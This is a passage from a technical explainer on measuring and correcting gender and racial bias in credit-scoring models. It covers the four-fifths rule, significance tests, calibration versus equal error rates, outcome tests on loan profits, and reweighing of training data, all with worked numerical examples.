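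However, a bank can fail equalised odds even when it treats equal risks equally. If 12% of short-tenure applicants of either sex default, the bank approves 42.1% of the women who would repay and 68.6% of the men. Among those who would default, it approves 18.2% of women and 40% of men. Both gaps arise because a larger share of women than men have short tenure, and the bank can't identify in advance the 88% of short-tenure applicants who would repay.

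### The four-fifths rule

Two groups' approval rates rarely match exactly, so auditors need to judge how large a gap matters. Many use the four-fifths rule, which divides a group's approval rate by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. In the example, the ratio is 40 / 66.7, or 0.60. To reach 0.8 without changing its decisions on men, the bank would have to approve 34 more women.

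The rule comes from US guidelines on hiring and promotion, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued in August 1978 as *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. Under the text reprinted in EEOC (2024), the agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The employer can then try to justify the procedure. The guidelines may not last much longer, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines.

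The four-fifths rule ignores how many people the approval rates are based on, so it is not a test of statistical significance. A lender that approves six of ten women and eight of ten men fails with a ratio of 0.75, though chance could easily produce such a gap. If it approves 78% of 10,000 women and 80% of 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.975 and it passes, even though a gap that size would very rarely arise by chance. Under the EEOC guidelines, a gap that passes the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and one that fails may not count if the numbers are small. In doubtful cases the agencies may look at results over a longer period.

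The result also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 90% of women and 98% of men has a ratio of 0.92 and passes comfortably, yet it refuses women five times as often as men. This happens with real data too. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* trained four models to predict which mortgage applications in New York State lenders had refused in 2017, and compared a racial minority with the majority. Its figures imply roughly these results for two of the models:

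| Model | Minority refused | Majority refused | Ratio of refusal rates | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.6% | 0.14% | 11.4 | 0.98 |
| Random forest | 51% | 30% | 1.7 | 0.70 |

Logistic regression looks much worse when one compares the groups' refusal rates than when one compares their approval rates. An auditor should therefore report the rates themselves, not just a ratio.

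### Testing whether a gap is due to chance

The chi-squared test, which earlier measured the link between gender and repayment, can also be used for gender and approval. The bank approved 60% of all its applicants, so if gender made no difference one would expect it to approve 60% of each group. Expected numbers are in brackets:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 (150) | 150 (100) | 250 |
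| Men | 500 (450) | 250 (300) | 750 |

Every count is 50 away from its expected value, so

χ² = 50²/150 + 50²/100 + 50²/450 + 50²/300 ≈ 55.6

If approval were unrelated to gender, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a value of 55.6. But the test doesn't identify the cause of the association.

Error rates are much harder to measure than approval rates, especially among people who default. A lender with 25 women who defaulted can estimate the share of them it approved, but if the true share is about half, the usual 95% margin of error is

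1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.196

or about 20 percentage points either way. In the example only 13 women would default. The bank approved four of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 58%. The difference between 30.8% for women and 40% for men is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and its χ² is only 0.37.

Reducing the margin of error to five points would require data on about 384 women who defaulted. At the example's default rate of 5.2%, the bank would need repayment records for about 7,400 women. Even the large European car lender had only 55 female defaulters in its test data, which gives a margin of around 13 points.

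Small groups also make gaps look larger than they are. If a bank approved 40% of would-be defaulters of each sex, and an auditor had data on 25 female and 25 male defaulters, the measured gap would average about 11 points in either direction. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues cite 2022 work by Lum, Zhang and Bower that corrects for this kind of uncertainty. A statistically insignificant gap doesn't prove fairness either, because a test on so few defaulters would usually miss a true gap of 20 points.

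### Fairness as conditional independence

Hurlin and colleagues show that a single test can cover all these criteria. Each one requires approval to be independent of gender, at least among people who are alike in some respect. Independent means that knowing someone's gender doesn't help to predict the decision. In symbols, with Ŷ for the decision, D for gender and C for whatever the compared people have in common:

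Ŷ ⊥ D | C

Statistical parity does not use C. In conditional statistical parity, C is a class of similar applicants. In equal opportunity, C means that the applicants would repay, and in equalised odds, C is the outcome, either repayment or default. The same approach can test calibration within groups if repayment replaces the decision.

The analyst makes a separate table of gender against approval for each class and calculates the expected counts within it. The test statistic adds up the results over every cell of every table:

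F = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

With one class, this is the ordinary chi-squared test. With more classes, the threshold for significance rises, to 5.99 for two, for example. In the job-tenure example, the total for equalised odds is 59.3, so the bank clearly fails. Nearly all of that total comes from people who would repay, who contribute 58.9, while people who would default contribute 0.37.

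This improves on the four-fifths rule because the lender can set the false-alarm rate in advance. It also combines evidence from several classes without an arbitrary rule about how many may fail.

### Finding the variables responsible

When a model fails the test, Hurlin and colleagues use a diagram called a fairness partial dependence plot to look for the cause. The analyst gives every applicant the same value for one variable, reruns the trained model and repeats the fairness test. For age, this might mean treating everybody as 25, then as 26, and so on up to 62. The plot shows the test's p-value for each value of the variable. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model were fair. If it rises above 5% anywhere on the plot, the variable may be a cause of the failure.

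They tried this on a decision tree built from the German Credit data. Six of its 14 variables were suspect: loan length, credit history, loan purpose, savings, current account status and telephone. The same six were suspect under conditional statistical parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity.

The plot shows where a gap arises but not whether it is justified. If the bank in the job-tenure example treated everyone as having long tenure, it would approve them all and the gap would vanish. Tenure would therefore be a suspect whether the model misjudged women with short tenure or assessed them correctly. A variable that strongly influences decisions is also likely to be a suspect, because giving every applicant the same value can push most of them towards the same decision. A lender should treat the plot as a list of variables to investigate, for example by comparing default rates for women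 and men with the same value of each variable.

### How model settings reversed the verdict

The most worrying result in the study concerns settings that developers rarely think of as ethical choices. A developer has to limit how many questions a decision tree may ask in a row and how small a group it may split. Normally the developer gives the computer a range of values and lets it search for the most accurate combination. Hurlin and colleagues changed only the ranges and got trees with opposite verdicts. None of these trees used gender:

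| | Original tree | Main alternative | Another alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum questions in a row | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Smallest group it may split | 2 | 56 | 8 |
| AUC | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.886 |
| p-value for statistical parity | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Verdict at the 5% level | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The last tree is almost exactly as accurate as the original, so a lender choosing by accuracy would have little reason to prefer either. It came from a larger experiment with 891 sets of ranges, of which 33 produced trees that failed statistical parity and had an AUC between 0.83 and 0.92. The study doesn't report how many of the 891 trees had an AUC in that range, so these figures don't show how common reversals are. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, since trees with settings like the original's usually consider a random selection of variables at each step.

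Still, a lender that tests only its final model for fairness may pass or fail because of a choice nobody examined. A lender could also try different settings until a model passed. That model might be fairer, or it might have passed by chance, and testing it on fresh data would help to show which.

These trees demonstrate the method but can't be used to draw conclusions about women, because the German gender variable is miscoded. The researchers' second dataset, the Taiwanese credit-card data mentioned earlier, doesn't have this problem. Women make up 60% of its customers, and 22.1% of all customers defaulted. After cleaning the data, Hurlin and colleagues trained six types of model on 17,408 customers, without gender as an input, and tested them on another 8,575.

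Boosted trees and a neural network failed statistical parity, with p-values of 0.022 and 0.049 respectively. The boosted trees also failed equal opportunity, with a p-value of 0.045. These were the only failures in 36 tests, which covered six models on six criteria. Even if every model were fair, about two tests would fail by chance at the 5% level, so three failures, all by modest margins, are weak evidence of unfairness.

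The researchers conclude that gender has no significant correlation with default in these data. The approval tests don't establish this, because a model can approve women and men at similar rates even if one group repays better. The data also covered customers who already had cards, so the approvals were hypothetical and people the bank had turned down were missing.

### Counterfactual fairness

All the criteria so far compare groups. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, concerns the individual. A decision about a man is fair in this sense if he would have had the same chance of approval had he been born a woman:

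P(approved if born a woman | man, x) = P(approved if born a man | man, x)

Here x is everything the lender knows about him. This is much more demanding than changing the gender on his application form. If he had been born a woman, he might have had a different job, income or credit history, and the model would have used those as inputs instead.

The lender therefore needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about how gender affects everything else. In the job-tenure example, 66.7% of men have long tenure compared with 40% of women, and the bank's records fit two explanations equally well. The first is that the women and men are otherwise alike, and that being a woman sometimes shortens a person's tenure but never lengthens it. In that case, 200 of the 500 men whom the bank approved would have had short tenure as women, and the bank would have refused them. The second is that gender has no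 effect on tenure, and the bank's advertising happened to attract women who had just changed jobs. In that case, being born a woman would not have changed the bank's decision about any of the men.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues doubt that anyone could write down a reliable causal model for most lending decisions, because human behaviour has so many causes. They also object that the criterion makes a firm responsible for inequalities it did not create. This second objection is less persuasive, because a bank decides how much to hold women's career breaks against an applicant even though it did not cause them.

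A deeper objection is that changing a person's gender changes much else. Someone born a girl instead of a boy might have had a different education, married someone else and never applied to this bank. It isn't clear that she is the same applicant in any useful sense, or which of these differences the comparison should include. Including all of them would require the lender to imagine a whole life, while including none would amount to changing one word on the form. Including some may be reasonable, but the lender would first have to decide which effects of gender are unfair, which is what the criterion was supposed to determine.

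### Older women and other subgroups

A lender can pass separate tests for gender and age and still treat older women badly. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of four groups. It approves 75 of the younger women and 75 of the older men, but only 45 of the older women and 45 of the younger men. The approval rate is then 60% for women, for men, for older people and for younger people. But the approval rate for older women is only 0.60 times the rate for older men. Hurlin and colleagues note that their framework can handle several attributes, though their tests cover only gender.

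Testing each combination of attributes soon leaves too few people in each subgroup. If 50 of the 250 women in the job-tenure example were over 60, only two or three of them would default at the average rate. Testing more subgroups also produces more false alarms. Two sexes, five age bands and four marital statuses make 40 subgroups, and at the 5% level about two of them would fail by chance even if the bank treated everyone alike. It makes sense to choose a few subgroups in advance, for reasons such as known career patterns, and to combine several years of data.

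### Looking beyond the decision

A lender that refuses 40% of women and 40% of men satisfies statistical parity even if the refused men only just missed the cut-off and the refused women were far from it. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, propose measuring how much a refused applicant would have to change to get approval. One applicant might need to earn $200 more and another $400 more. They define effort as the smallest total change that would get the applicant approved, with each change weighted by its difficulty. One version also accounts for how one change affects another, such as a higher income lowering the debt-to-income ratio.

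On real mortgage data, Fang and colleagues found that refused women needed more effort than refused men to gain approval, even when the model met standard fairness criteria. This matters because people far from approval may give up. But the size of the gap depends on the weights, and refused women may be further from approval because their risk is actually higher. Checking this would require repayment records.

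*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, also from 2026, compares rankings instead of decisions, so it needs no cut-off. Each applicant's error is the distance between the predicted probability of default and the actual outcome, so a prediction of 10% gives an error of 0.10 if the applicant repays and 0.90 if they default. The metric then ranks everyone from the smallest error to the largest and plots how each group's share of the total error builds up along the ranking. A score of 1 means the two groups' curves coincide, and a lower score means they diverge.

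A simulation exposed a serious flaw in this score. About 10% of the 5,000 simulated people belonged to a minority that was no different from the majority. When the researchers added random noise to the minority's predictions, its average error under logistic regression rose from 0.052 to 0.110. The fairness score should have fallen, but it rose from 0.59 to 0.72. The same thing happened with three other types of model. The cause is an adjustment that makes both curves end at the same point. When the groups differ in size, this adjustment pushes the curves apart.

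The paper corrects for this with a permutation test. It subtracts the gap expected from group size alone, then shuffles the group labels 2,000 times and counts how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. The corrected test did not flag the original predictions (p = 0.70 for logistic regression) but did flag the noisy ones (p = 0.0009). A bank with few female customers should therefore rely on the test rather than the raw score.

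When the researchers applied the test to the New York mortgages, all four models failed, and the researchers concluded that the unfairness lies in the data rather than in any particular model. The test can't support that conclusion, because groups with different refusal rates will usually have different errors even if every predicted probability is right. The paper's figures imply that lenders refused about 31% of minority applicants and 17% of the majority. A model that gets the probability exactly right has an average error of 0.28 for someone with a 17% chance of refusal and 0.43 for someone with a 31% chance. The models were also predicting lenders' decisions, not repayment, so a model that copied a prejudiced lender perfectly would have no errors and would pass.

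## Comparing predicted risk and profit between groups

Calibration within groups concerns the lender's estimate of risk, not its decision. Women and men with the same predicted probability of default should go on to default at the same rate, and that rate should match the prediction:

P(default | prediction = p, woman) = P(default | prediction = p, man) = p

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define calibration as a match between predicted probabilities and actual outcome rates within each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that people with the same score default at the same rate in both groups. This version also works for credit scores, which aren't probabilities.

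The blind model in the job-tenure example fails on either definition. It predicts a default rate of 9.75% for the 400 people with short tenure, which is correct for the group as a whole, but the actual rate is 6% among the women and 12% among the men. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such a prediction gives its users a reason to treat the groups differently. At this bank's cut-off of 9%, a loan officer who knew the true rates would approve the women and refuse the men, although the model rates them as equally risky.

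Analysts usually test calibration by sorting borrowers into bands of predicted risk and comparing women's and men's default rates within each band. The test would miss the mistake at this bank, because the bank lends only to people with long tenure, and 4% of both the women and the men among them default, as the model predicted. The pattern of refusals doesn't reveal the mistake either, because a stricter bank, with a cut-off of 5% instead of 9%, would approve and refuse the same people if it knew everyone's true risk.

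The bank could detect the error only from the repayment records of people it refused, and even those would barely be enough. The difference between 9 defaults among 150 women and 30 among 250 men just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. When a bank has few female customers, its model can be badly wrong about them without the bank having enough data to prove it.

### Using profit to test prices

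The error shows up in the bank's profits if it lends to everyone and charges each borrower the break-even rate for their predicted risk. Suppose again that its funds cost 3% and it recovers nothing from defaulters. Everyone with short tenure pays 14.1%. The bank priced both groups' loans to return 3%, but it earns 7.3% on the women and 0.4% on the men, so it has overcharged the women for their risk and undercharged the men.

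This comparison is a version of the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for detecting discrimination. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel explain his reasoning in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016). If a lender holds everyone to the same standard, minority borrowers should repay as often as white borrowers, even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average. If minority borrowers repay more often, the lender may be accepting only exceptionally good minority applicants.

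### Why default rates can mislead

Comparing repayment rates has a weakness known as inframarginality, which also undermined Caire and Fernandez Vidal's claim that women face a stricter test. A cut-off determines how risky the last person approved may be, but a group's default rate is an average over everyone approved, including people far below the cut-off. Suppose a lender estimates every risk correctly and approves anyone below 10%:

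| | Approved with a 2% risk | Approved with a 9% risk | Average default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 20 | 3.4% |
| Men | 50 | 50 | 5.5% |

Approved women can default less often than approved men even when both faced the same cut-off. Average default rates can also hide a stricter cut-off for women. If a lender refused women above an 8% risk of default and men above 10%, but most of the women it approved had a 7% risk and most of the men a 2% risk, the women would default more often.

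Real credit scores show the same effect. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) used US repayment rates for white and Black people at each score as its predictions, so the predictions were calibrated by construction. If a lender approved everyone with at least a 50% predicted chance of repaying, 91.0% of approved white borrowers would repay, compared with 78.5% of approved Black borrowers.

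Comparing profit avoids part of this problem because the lender can charge riskier borrowers more. In the table above, the break-even rates are 5.1% for a 2% risk and 13.2% for a 9% risk. If the lender charges those rates, it earns 3% on both women and men, whatever share of each group is safer. But if it charges every approved borrower 13.2%, it earns 9.3% on the women and 7.0% on the men, because safer borrowers of both sexes overpay and a larger share of the women are safer. Returns can also differ between groups if the lender dislikes risk, because it will then want a higher return from riskier borrowers and earn more from whichever group has more of them.

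*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) offers another remedy, which is to look at approvals and repayment together. The test suggests discrimination against women only if women are approved less often and those who get loans repay more often than men. If women were simply the safer group, a single cut-off would normally give them the higher approval rate too. In Caire and Fernandez Vidal's illustrative figures, women repay better and have the higher approval rate, so the test finds no evidence of a stricter standard for women.

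Gaebler and Goel prove that a finding of discrimination is correct if women's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the estimated chance of repayment increases. This is likely when the lender can tell safe from risky applicants about equally well in both groups. They found that the condition roughly held for Black and white applicants, and for Hispanic and white applicants, at an online lender. It can fail when one group's risks are more spread out. In their counterexample, a lender applies the same cut-off to both groups and approves 50% of one, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The test would wrongly report discrimination against the second group. Noisier scores for one group, which Blattner and Nelson found among minority mortgage applicants, could cause this failure.

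### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

The best evidence on profit by gender comes from *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a large US online platform that approves and prices unsecured personal loans without human involvement. The main data cover 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and include borrowers' monthly repayments and every variable in the platform's risk model. The platform did not record gender or race, so it inferred gender from first names and race from names and addresses, using the BISG method.

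The researchers pooled each group's loans and calculated the annual return, the yearly interest rate r at which the repayments are worth exactly the amount lent:

amount lent = Σ (repayments in month t) / (1 + r)^(t/12)

This measure accounts for the size and timing of repayments. The table gives the results, along with those of a simulation in which the lender switched to a model that used gender and race. The annual percentage rate (APR) is the yearly cost of a loan to the borrower.

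| | Women | Men | Black borrowers | White borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 10.5% | 11.8% | 13.4% | 10.7% |
| Average APR | 19.6% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| Lender's annual return | 9.1% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Simulated change in approval rate (points) | +1.5 | −0.5 | −3 | +1 |
| Simulated change in average APR (points) | about 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 | about 0 |

Women paid almost the same rates as men but defaulted less often, so the lender earned more from them. The 0.8-percentage-point gap is modest for any one borrower. A woman with the average loan for women, about $9,400, would save roughly $4 a month if her APR were 0.8 points lower.

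The result for race is the opposite. Black borrowers paid higher rates than White borrowers, but the difference did not cover their higher default rate, and the lender earned less from them than from White, Hispanic or Asian borrowers. By the outcome test, the platform favoured Black borrowers and men. An aware model would therefore help women while making credit harder to get and more expensive for Black applicants, so anyone who wants lenders to use gender for accuracy has to explain why the same argument does not apply to race.

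Coots and colleagues examined three possible explanations for the gaps, including the lender's aversion to risk. The lender did aim for higher returns on riskier loans, but men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups, and their loans had higher target returns. Risk aversion should therefore have made these loans more profitable, but they were less profitable.

Another possibility was that men and Black borrowers were better at shopping around and took only the cheapest offers. But the gaps remained when the researchers used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. This test is less convincing than the others because the researchers had to predict returns on loans that people never took out, using a simple formula fitted to data from people who did borrow.

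The researchers favour miscalibration as the explanation. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained a blind model on the same variables. That model slightly overestimated women's risk, was about right for men, and clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. An aware model removed these errors but, as with the car loans, hardly improved the AUC (0.667, compared with 0.665 for the blind model).

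A reconstructed model may make different mistakes from the original, so the researchers also compared borrowers charged the same APR, which should reflect the platform's own estimate of their risk. Women defaulted slightly less often than men at a given APR, and Black borrowers more often than white ones. This makes it much more likely that the platform's model made the same errors, though it doesn't show what caused them. Women were about 40% of the borrowers and men 43%, so a shortage of women in the data probably isn't the cause. The permitted variables may miss something relevant to repayment, such as help from family in a bad month.

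The inferred attributes add uncertainty. The platform could not assign a gender to 17% of borrowers, and this group's default rate was 12.3%, higher than for women or men. If the model was right on average, its overestimates for women must have been balanced by underestimates for others, some of whom may be in this group. Wrong guesses about gender would probably also make the measured gap too small. The results were similar when the researchers assigned each borrower to the most likely group instead of weighting by probability.

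The audit concerns only prices, so a lender could pass the profit test while turning away reliable women at random, as long as it offered fair rates to the rest. The simulated changes in approvals are less certain than the returns, because the simulation applies a model trained on borrowers to applicants the platform had refused. Women's average APR would stay about the same in the simulation, which is odd if the platform had been overcharging them. Perhaps the additional women approved would be riskier and pay more, offsetting lower rates for the others. The audit also covered only one lender, whose borrowers were repaying during the pandemic, which may have affected women and men differently.

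### Calibration of credit scores

Bennett (2025), in *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending*, summarises a study by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang that found a similar pattern for women among subprime borrowers, people whom lenders consider high-risk. Women's credit scores were about 6 to 8 points lower than those of men with similar payment histories, debts and lengths of credit history. This gap is weak evidence of a biased score, since the researchers may not have controlled for everything in the formula. Their calibration test is more informative because it compares how often men and women with the same score defaulted. Women generally defaulted as often as men or less often, which suggests that the score overstates some women's risk. On most types of loan, the score was also slightly more accurate at ranking men by risk than at ranking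 women.

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) covers race and family background with much larger data, linking credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a VantageScore 4.0 of 650, 61% of Black people, 52% of Hispanic people, 47% of White people and 39% of Asian people fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next four years. The share was 54% for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth by income and 43% for those whose parents were in the richest fifth. The score therefore underestimated the risk of disadvantaged groups, as the platform's model did for Black borrowers. These delinquencies include unpaid phone and utility bills, so they are not the same as defaults on a new loan.

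The company behind the score had reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, using the racial make-up of each person's postal district in place of their race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and showed that this substitution was the main reason for it. District-level estimates hide differences between Black and White neighbours, so a lender that relies on them can wrongly conclude that its score is calibrated.

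Blattner and Nelson, by contrast, found no such miscalibration among US mortgage applicants. Mortgage applicants have better credit than the general population, so both results could be right. The score's accuracy also matters. Albanesi and Vamossy found that a widely used score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores, who are the most likely to be near a cut-off.

This evidence does not show whether general credit scores are calibrated for women. Bakker and colleagues found that women and men had nearly identical average scores and did not examine gender further. Women could have the same average score as men and still repay better than men at every score.

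### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When default rates differ between groups, a lender generally cannot have both calibrated predictions and equal error rates. This conflict became well known through COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The program's developer replied that defendants with high-risk ratings reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Chouldechova showed that the two findings are linked by the difference in overall reoffending rates, which were 51% for the Black defendants in the data and 39% for the white defendants.

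The argument uses precision, which in lending is the share of approved applicants who repay. Write V for precision, R for the share of all applicants in a group who would repay, A₁ for the approval rate among those who would repay, and A₀ for the approval rate among those who would default. Out of n applicants, the lender approves n × R × A₁ who repay. For every approved applicant who repays, (1 − V)/V approved applicants default. Multiplying the two gives the number of defaulters approved, and dividing by n × (1 − R), the number who would default, gives

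A₀ = R/(1 − R) × (1 − V)/V × A₁

Chouldechova states the same identity for high-risk ratings instead of approvals. In the job-tenure example, precision is 96% for both sexes, so (1 − V)/V is 1/24. Among women, 237 would repay and 13 would default, so A₀ must be 0.76 times A₁. Among men, 700 would repay and 50 would default, so A₀ must be 0.58 times A₁. These different ratios rule out equalised odds, which requires women and men to have the same A₀ and the same A₁. Equal precision and equalised odds are compatible only if the groups have equal default rates, or if the lender approves no defaulters or nobody at all.

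The conflict can be mild. If women and men defaulted at the rates in the fintech audit, and precision and A₁ were equal for both groups, a lender that approved 40% of the women who would default would approve 35% of the men who would default. The gap is larger when the groups' default rates differ more.

Equal precision is not quite the same as calibration, since calibrated scores can produce unequal precision, as the US credit scores did. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the predictions themselves. Suppose that in both groups the average prediction is h among people who default and l among people who repay. If the predictions are calibrated, a group's average prediction equals its default rate, b, so

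b = b × h + (1 − b) × l, or b/(1 − b) = l/(1 − h)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their default rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where h = 1 and l = 0 and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal default rates or nearly perfect prediction.

The job-tenure example shows what happens when a lender corrects its calibration. The aware model here predicts 6% for women with short tenure and 12% for men with short tenure:

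| Average prediction | Women who repay | Men who repay | Women who default | Men who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 7.4% | 5.8% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Aware model | 5.2% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 8.8% |

The blind model predicts higher risk for women who would repay than for men who would repay. The aware model is calibrated within groups, but it reverses the imbalance, predicting higher risk for the men who would repay than for the women.

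Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, express the trade-off as a sum. For any model whose predictions are right for the population as a whole,

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (women's share of defaulters − women's share of repayers)

Miscalibration is the difference between women's and men's default rates at the same prediction, and imbalance is the difference between their average predictions at the same outcome. Each is a total across predictions or outcomes, with more weight on those where both sexes are well represented. In thousandths, the blind model has a miscalibration of −5.6 and an imbalance of 2.9, while the aware model has a miscalibration of 0 and an imbalance of −2.7. The two measures add up to −2.7 for both models.

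Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget" and conclude that greater accuracy shrinks it. In their experiments, tools that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and to increase the total when they made the model less accurate. The name is misleading, because errors with opposite signs cancel in the total. Both of the blind model's errors hurt women, who default less than men with the same prediction and get higher predictions than men with the same outcome. But the two errors partly offset each other in the sum, and the blind model's total is almost identical to the aware model's. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that such cancelling has no moral significance, so a lender should look at the components.

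### Which criterion suits lending

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a way to resolve the conflict, although they consider calibration crucial for a tool that estimates risk. Calibration matters especially for lenders that set prices by risk, because a woman whose risk the lender overestimates pays too much even if she gets the loan. Coots and colleagues similarly treat equal prices for equally creditworthy people as a standard of fairness, but US law makes this standard hard to meet by forbidding lenders to use gender.

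Kozodoi and colleagues, whom Hurlin and colleagues cite, prefer equal error rates for credit scoring. The moral argument for equal error rates is that people who behave alike deserve to be treated alike.

A lender has to decide before anyone has repaid, and it can't tell which people with the same risk will do so. Equalising approval rates among future repayers, though appealing, can therefore require different cut-offs for women and men with the same risk. Calibration seems the better requirement for a lender's predictions, with error rates used to find out whom its mistakes harm.

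Calibration is still a weak guarantee. Suppose the bank in the job-tenure example ignored tenure and predicted 5.2% for every woman and 6.7% for every man. These predictions would be calibrated within each sex. With a cut-off of 6%, the bank would approve all the women and refuse all the men, including 500 men with a true risk of 4%. Gaebler and Goel mention redlining as a real example, in which lenders ignored signs of individual creditworthiness to justify refusing racial minorities.

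The result also depends on which groups the analyst compares. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) describes an algorithm whose scores are calibrated by race, by age and by combinations of the two, but not by sex. The same score then indicates the same risk for two people when they are grouped by race, but different risks when they are grouped as a woman and a man. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration cannot solve it, because someone must first decide which groups are relevant to an applicant's risk.

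A lender should therefore also check how well its model separates safe from risky borrowers within each group. A model that assigns every woman with little credit history the average risk for such women may be perfectly calibrated, but it overstates the risk of the reliable ones. With better information about these women, the lender could approve more of the reliable ones while keeping the model calibrated.

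## Correcting the training data

If a model makes inaccurate predictions about women because of the records it was trained on, a lender can change those records. It can delete some, duplicate some, create artificial ones, weight them differently, alter their values or collect more. Each method assumes a particular cause of the error. If that assumption is wrong, the correction may do nothing or may shift the error onto other people.

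Lenders also use "balancing" to mean either having as many women as men in the data or having as many defaults as repayments, and achieving one does not achieve the other.

### Giving women and men equal weight

A lender with too few women can delete randomly chosen men until the numbers match, which engineers call undersampling. The bank in the job-tenure example would keep 250 of its 750 men. It could instead copy each woman's record twice (oversampling), or have the training algorithm count each woman three times. With copies or weights, the 150 women with short tenure count as 450 and their nine defaults as 27, so the blind model's estimate for short tenure becomes

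(27 + 30) / (450 + 250) = 8.1%

The bank now approves everyone, including the 250 men with a 12% risk, as it would if it really had 750 women. The model's overestimate of the risk of women with short tenure has fallen from 3.75 to 2.1 percentage points, but its underestimate of the men's risk has grown from 2.25 to 3.9 points.

Deleting men gives the same estimate on average, but the result depends on which men the computer happens to delete. In about one draw in five, enough male defaulters remain to push the estimate above 9%, and the bank refuses all 400 people with short tenure. Copying avoids this problem because it discards nothing, but it adds no information. The bank is still estimating the women's default rate from nine real defaults, and a significance test that treats the copies as separate people will make the estimate look more certain than it is.

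Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues describe a more general approach, which is to weight the training data to resemble the population the model will be used on. This assumes that the people on record are typical of their group. Selective labels make that doubtful, because the bank has no repayment records for the women it refused, and weighting cannot make up for the missing records.

### Making gender and default independent

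Reweighing, a method by Kamiran and Calders, has a different aim. It removes the association between group and outcome from the training data without changing any record. Each person gets the weight

weight = (group's share of people × outcome's share of people) / share of people with both

Women are 25% of the bank's customers, 6.3% of customers defaulted, and 1.3% are women who defaulted. The weight for those women is therefore 0.25 × 0.063 / 0.013, or about 1.21.

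| Customers | Number | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Women who defaulted | 13 | 1.212 |
| Women who repaid | 237 | 0.988 |
| Men who defaulted | 50 | 0.945 |
| Men who repaid | 700 | 1.004 |

With these weights, the people with short tenure have 39.3 defaults out of 399.5, so the blind model estimates their default rate at 9.8%. The bank still refuses all of them. The estimate rose slightly because the bank's female customers default less often than its male customers, and reweighing cancels that advantage by making each woman's default count for more.

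The effect is clearer in an aware model. Within each group, reweighing multiplies the odds of default by the overall odds and divides them by the group's own odds. The estimate for women with short tenure rises from 6% to 7.3%, while the estimate for men with short tenure falls from 12% to 11.4%. At a 9% cut-off the decisions stay the same, but a bank with a 7% cut-off would refuse these women, whom it would have approved without reweighing.

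The women's estimate moves further than the men's because the overall default rate is close to the larger group's. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the consequences in 3,000 rounds of simulation, with 10,000 people in each dataset. In one setting, a minority of 20% had an event rate of 7%, compared with 10% for the majority. Their main concern is medicine, but if the event is default, this minority resembles women in many loan portfolios. Reweighing raised the share of the minority that the model predicted would have the event from 4.7% to 6.4%, and lowered the majority's share from 8.5% to 8.1%. The gap between the groups shrank by more than half, so a fairness report would show an improvement. But a lender that refused everyone the model flagged would have refused about a third more women.

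For a minority that defaults more often, reweighing has the opposite effect. In another simulation, where the minority's event rate was 13.5%, reweighing raised the share of its events that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. For a lender, that would mean more loans to people who go on to default. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every setting, so a lender tracking only accuracy would not notice the effect.

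Reweighing makes more sense when the recorded outcomes are themselves unfair. If a bank trains a model on the decisions of loan officers who approved too few women, the weights make the approved women count for more, which helps counteract the officers' bias. Ionescu and colleagues make the same point about illnesses that doctors underdiagnose in some groups.

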